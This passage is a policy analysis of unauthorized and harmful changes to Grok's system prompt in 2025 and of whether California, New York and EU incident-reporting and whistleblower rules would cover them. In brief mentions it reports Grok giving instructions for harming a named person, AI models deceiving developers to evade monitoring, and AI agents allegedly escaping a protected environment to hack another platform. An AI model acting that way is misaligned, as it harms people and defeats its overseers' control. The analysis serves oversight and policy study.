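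Control over system prompts also matters for preventing Grok from helping people make weapons. xAI lists the prompts among its safeguards because they contain high-priority instructions to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who can add an unauthorized instruction about South Africa can presumably also delete one about nerve gas. Grok would still have its safety training and filters, so the deletion might not do much harm. But if xAI relies on these instructions as a safeguard, it should say who is allowed to remove them.

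The August version also contains two statements about detection that are hard to reconcile with the July incident. xAI wrote that it watches Grok's public conversations and responds rapidly to risks, but six weeks earlier it had needed at least three hours to switch the bot off after its staff noticed the bad replies. xAI also conceded that reports from outsiders are less useful for AI than for social media, because most people use AI in private.

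xAI wrote that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. Less than four weeks later, it fired Devin Kim, who says in his lawsuit that xAI fired him for his safety complaints.

In December, xAI (2025) assigned auditing to "risk owners", the employees responsible for particular risks, who check whether the company is following the framework. Since the framework has no rule about prompts, the company could pass such an audit even if anyone could edit them. The risk owners also watch for incidents, partly by monitoring public comments on X, which is sensible but works only for failures that people can see.

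The June 30, 2026, version comes closest to addressing the unauthorized changes. xAI (2026) commits to a written security goal that covers insiders and to regular reviews of who has access to its systems. It also accepts warnings from employees as a way of finding incidents. If the company applies its access limits to prompts, few people should now be able to change them without authorization, as somebody did in May 2025.

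It is unclear whether xAI does so. The company says it bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information. The standard requires an organization to review and approve changes to its systems before making them, but lets it decide which kinds of change count. xAI could therefore count edits to Grok's prompt as system changes or treat them as everyday content. xAI also lists events that may lead it to re-evaluate a model, such as a new release or a serious incident. The list doesn't mention new system prompts, although one could fall under a broader category of changes that increase risk.

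### What SpaceX told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe the risks that could hurt their value. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3, contains nearly forty pages of risk factors. They don't mention the changes of February, May or July 2025, the possibility that an employee might alter Grok's instructions, or any review of prompts.

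A few passages come close. SpaceX warns that the "prompts" behind its AI products may have flaws, which may be hard to detect. It lists "insiders" among the possible attackers of its computer systems, but the harm it describes is mostly stolen data and interrupted service. It also says people have alleged that Grok is susceptible to "data poisoning", in which somebody plants bad material in the data a model learns from. An investor who knew nothing about 2025 would probably read this as a threat from outside the company.

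SpaceX is much more specific about Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which it says could lead to lawsuits, investigations and angry advertisers. It also discloses that authorities in several countries were already investigating sexual images made with its AI. The link between these warnings and the July episode comes from Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*, which treats that episode as an earlier case of Grok being bad for business.

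The omission may be legal. SpaceX says its list of past examples isn't complete, and nobody has shown that the three Grok changes cost it a meaningful amount of money. Its revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, mostly from things other than chatbots. The past events it does describe tend to be expensive. In 2024, for example, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, over the conduct of X, which SpaceX didn't own at the time. So a securities filing is a poor place to look for internal failures that embarrassed a company without costing it much.

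SpaceX says it is still giving its AI business "controls and procedures appropriate for a larger organization", and that many of the steps are "not yet complete". This could bear on the promises of May 2025, though it may refer mainly to management and accounting. The statement is too general for an investor to learn whether an employee could still change Grok's prompts without review.

Four days after the shares began trading, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to labor unions, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to complain about other omissions from the filing. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), the group objected that SpaceX hadn't disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March, or a March post in which Musk said that xAI was "being rebuilt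 from the foundations up". The group owns no SpaceX shares, and its concern was whether the company had overvalued xAI. The departures also make a fuller account of 2025 less likely, because some of the people best placed to write one no longer work at xAI.

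## Whether incident-reporting laws would have caught these changes

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require developers of powerful AI models to report certain incidents to a government office. California's law wouldn't require a report on any of the three Grok changes if somebody made them today, and New York's wouldn't either once it takes effect in January 2027. The European rules might require one for the July replies, although xAI could argue otherwise.

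### The three reporting duties

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
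3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

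New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original text and uses California's four-part definition almost word for word. The broader bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also listed a critical failure of the controls on who can modify a model, if the failure was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Such a failure is closer to what happened at xAI in May than anything in the final law.

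The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets deadlines for reporting these incidents and lists what a report should contain. xAI signed that chapter in 2025, but not the code's other two, on transparency and copyright.

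| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
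| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summary from January 2027 | The same from January 2028 | Nothing, as a rule |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

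Both states also require a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the European dates.

The company appears to expect all three laws to apply to it. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX named them among xAI's regulatory risks. The company is also big enough to be fined in both states, which can penalize only developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California's maximum fine equals about 28 minutes of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The European maximum would be roughly $560 million if the whole group's revenue counts.

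Congress could still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September, which would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it. It also lets California accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

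### The three Grok changes under each definition

The February and May changes both fall outside the American definition for two reasons. Somebody altered the reply bot's prompt, while the definition's first item covers only weights, and nobody died or was injured. To include either change, the definition would have had to both cover prompts and drop the injury requirement.

The July update poses a further problem because xAI never said it was unauthorized. Of SB 53's remaining categories, the closest fit is "loss of control", which many people would say describes the hours before xAI switched the bot off. The law doesn't define the phrase, but this category also requires death or bodily injury. If somebody had followed Grok's instructions for harming Will Stancil, xAI would have had to decide whether it had lost control of its model or the model had merely followed bad instructions.

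This gap could matter in a far more serious case. Suppose an employee secretly deletes the line in Grok's prompt that tells it to refuse requests about nerve gas, and one person dies as a result. The employee didn't access or change the weights, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Unless the company decides that it lost control of Grok, it probably wouldn't have to report the incident under either state's law.

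The European definition is more likely to cover the July incident, because a malfunction of an AI system can count even if the fault is in software around the model. The harm is harder to establish. EU rules on data protection and discrimination protect fundamental rights, and Grok had made false or abusive claims about named people. Under the code, developers should also consider the risks from hateful and false content. A regulator could therefore argue that the July replies involved a breach of such rules, which would give the company 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved.

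The company could answer that, on this reading, nearly every false statement a chatbot makes about a living person would be a serious incident. That objection has some merit. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open and gives developers some leeway. The company is the first to decide whether an episode was a serious incident, and it has a strong incentive to decide that an embarrassing one was not.

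The May change would be a weaker case under the same rules, because Grok kept raising a racial claim but it is hard to identify a person whose rights this breached. The hidden rule in February restricted what users could learn about two powerful men, which is troubling but probably not one of the listed harms.

If the company did report, the AI Office would learn much of what xAI withheld from the public. Under the code, its reports should give the start and end dates, the people affected and the chain of events. The final report should also include a root cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and any bypassed safeguards. For the May change, a proper analysis would need the inserted text. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, with updates at least every four weeks until then. But EU confidentiality rules protect these reports, so users would still have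 only what the company chose to publish.

### An unapproved weight edit and a skipped test

Suppose an engineer retrains Grok slightly without approval, and nobody is harmed. The first item in the American definition covers unauthorized changes to weights, so here the lack of injury is the only reason the change wouldn't be reportable under that item. The injury requirement also applies to theft. If an outsider copied all of Grok's weights, neither state would require a report unless somebody died or was injured, or another item applied.

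The European code is less clear. It gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including "exfiltration" of weights, which it defines broadly enough to include an "unauthorised actor" gaining access to weights in secure storage. An engineer who broke into that storage might count as one, but an engineer who had permission to use the weights and didn't get approval for this edit probably wouldn't. Even a break-in might not be reportable if it did no harm, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm and takes precedence over the code.

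Skipping a safety test isn't an incident under any of these rules. It can still be illegal in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer's framework promises a test before each release and the developer skips it, the attorney general can seek a fine. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, so hiding the skipped test would require an omission or a false statement, either of which can bring a fine. New York's law will work the same way.

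However, this approach rewards vague promises. xAI writes that it "may" perform a post-mortem, so it breaks no promise by skipping one. Its framework also has no rule on who may edit a prompt, so an employee who edits one without approval doesn't clearly breach it. SB 53 does require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so xAI would at least have to explain any further weakening of its commitments.

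Someone also has to find out that the test was skipped. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the US advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The European AI Office has an advantage because signatories agree to keep detailed records of their model evaluations and provide them on request. An official who asked for a particular result would either get it or learn that it was missing.

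| Case | Reportable in California or New York? | Reportable in the EU? | Change to the American definition that would include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February rule about sources | No | Probably not | Cover prompts and drop the injury requirement |
| May instruction | No | Probably not | The same |
| July update | No | Arguable | Also cover changes with unintended effects |
| Unapproved, harmless weight edit | No | Probably not | Drop the injury requirement |
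| Skipped safety test | No, but possibly a breach of the framework | No, but possibly a breach of the code | Add missed safety procedures |

Even the wider wording might not cover the February change if a reviewer unknowingly approved the line, because the company could then truthfully say the change was authorized.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU can also address the public replies through its Digital Services Act. The law requires the largest online platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. They must assess these risks every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue.

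The act imposes no general duty to report incidents like the Grok changes, but the European Commission can open an investigation without such a report, on the basis of a newspaper article or a complaint. It can also demand internal documents and fine a company that gives misleading answers. In July 2025, for example, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the Commission to investigate Grok after it insulted Polish politicians.

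The Commission's first fine against X under the act, €120 million in December 2025, concerned the platform's paid blue check marks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, not Grok. In January 2026, the Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on X, mainly because of sexualized images of real people. As part of the investigation, it is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the platform, which bears directly on the 2025 episodes.

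This is probably the strongest legal tool available for the July update. The Commission could ask X which tests the update had passed and who approved it, whether or not anybody classified the replies as a serious incident. It could also ask who edited the prompt in May. But investigators would need a reason to ask, and that reason usually comes from something the public has already seen. The act also concerns what happens on X, so it is much less useful for a fault in the separate Grok app or in a model that only employees use.

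### What whistleblowers can add

If a failure doesn't show in the model's output and doesn't meet the definition of an incident, regulators will probably hear of it only from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who disclose a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but the law doesn't list journalists.

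*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a large developer to offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems and to give the person who made a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. If a fired employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. This demanding standard would help an employee whose employer blamed poor performance.

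The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the reply bot probably isn't covered. xAI reportedly had few safety staff in January 2026, so the protected group could be tiny. The definition uses a slightly broader meaning of a critical safety incident, which also counts property damage from tampering with model weights, but the broader meaning affects who is protected, not what the company must report.

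Employees without safety jobs can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. An employee who reported that the company had skipped a test promised in its framework should therefore have protection. An employee who reported a colleague for bypassing review to add a line about South Africa would have a weaker claim to protection, because it isn't obvious which law the colleague had broken.

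The danger Devin Kim says he raised about biological weapons could well qualify as a catastrophic risk, but his findings on racial discrimination wouldn't. The alleged attempt to avoid European testing might not qualify either, because it concerned EU rules and not SB 53. The date also matters, because xAI fired him two weeks before California's governor signed the act.

New York offers less, since the final version of its RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, along with third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter considered the existing protections too limited and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office, which opened one in November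 2025.

Incident-reporting laws are most likely to catch a skipped test, because several people usually know that a test was due, and least likely to catch an edit that one person makes alone at 3:15 a.m. and reverses before anyone else logs in.

### Whether to lower the threshold

The usual argument for reporting smaller failures is that they warn of larger ones. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other aviation workers in the United States. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that people report promptly, so they have a reason to come forward. Neither American AI law has a comparable incentive. A company that files a report in California gets no immunity, and the office that receives the report may pass the information to other authorities.

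The February change looks like a near miss that could have helped prevent the May one. If xAI had been required to report how the rule about sources got into the prompt, an official could have asked in March whether a single employee could still change the prompt. Eighty days passed between the public discovery of the February rule and the South Africa replies, which is ample time to fix an access setting.

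xAI and anyone who followed the news already knew about the February change, but nobody had the power to demand a fix from the company. California's emergency office must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 doesn't give it the power to order changes. A lower reporting threshold alone might only have produced an official record of a problem that xAI continued to neglect.

The European code comes closest to using near misses. It defines one as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and it asks companies to include relevant data on near misses when they report a serious incident. A near miss alone requires no report. The drafters recognized that the information that explains an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices the harm, so they want companies to track it beforehand and keep it for at least five years.

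The best objection to a lower threshold is that an office that got thousands of reports could easily overlook the few that mattered. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI developers including SpaceX's AI business, cites reports that several of the developers were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. These are allegations, but they suggest how quickly incident reports could pile up.

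The number of reports depends on what companies have to count. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.01% of Grok's public replies are seriously wrong. At the bot's autumn 2025 rate, reporting each one would produce about 11,500 reports a year. If the company reported unapproved changes instead, and one software change in 1,000 is unapproved, as in the earlier example, it would file about sixty, few enough for one official to read. The July episode would count as one bad update, however many antisemitic replies followed.

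Opponents have other reasonable points. Reports cost money to prepare, which matters more to a small developer than to SpaceX. Many unapproved changes are trivial, such as spelling corrections. A strict rule could also discourage useful emergency repairs. An engineer who discovers at night that Grok is praising Hitler might leave it running to avoid having to report an unreviewed fix. And a company could reduce its count of unapproved changes by loosening its approval rules or having a manager approve changes afterwards.

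Those problems call for a carefully written rule, but they don't justify keeping an injury requirement that excludes nearly every unauthorized change. A workable version could require companies to log every unapproved change to weights, prompts or the code around them, and to report the total each quarter. They would send a full report only if the change reached the public or weakened a safeguard. An emergency repair would go in the log without penalty if somebody reviewed it the next day. This rule would have covered the February and May changes. Covering the July update would require another clause, for approved updates that the company has to withdraw because of harmful replies.

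New York could move in this direction fairly easily, since the RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements. California would probably need new legislation. Its Department of Technology must review the SB 53 definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers by January 2027, but that review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident. ARI quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

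Even a well-drafted reporting law covers only the incidents a company discovers. California's 15-day deadline runs from the developer's discovery of an incident, so it may never start for a company that keeps poor logs. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a protected environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI didn't discover this until days later. The California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit in November alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A reporting rule for prompt changes would need a similar expectation that companies monitor their systems. Otherwise, a company that never compared Grok's live instructions with the approved ones could truthfully report that it had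 found no unauthorized changes.
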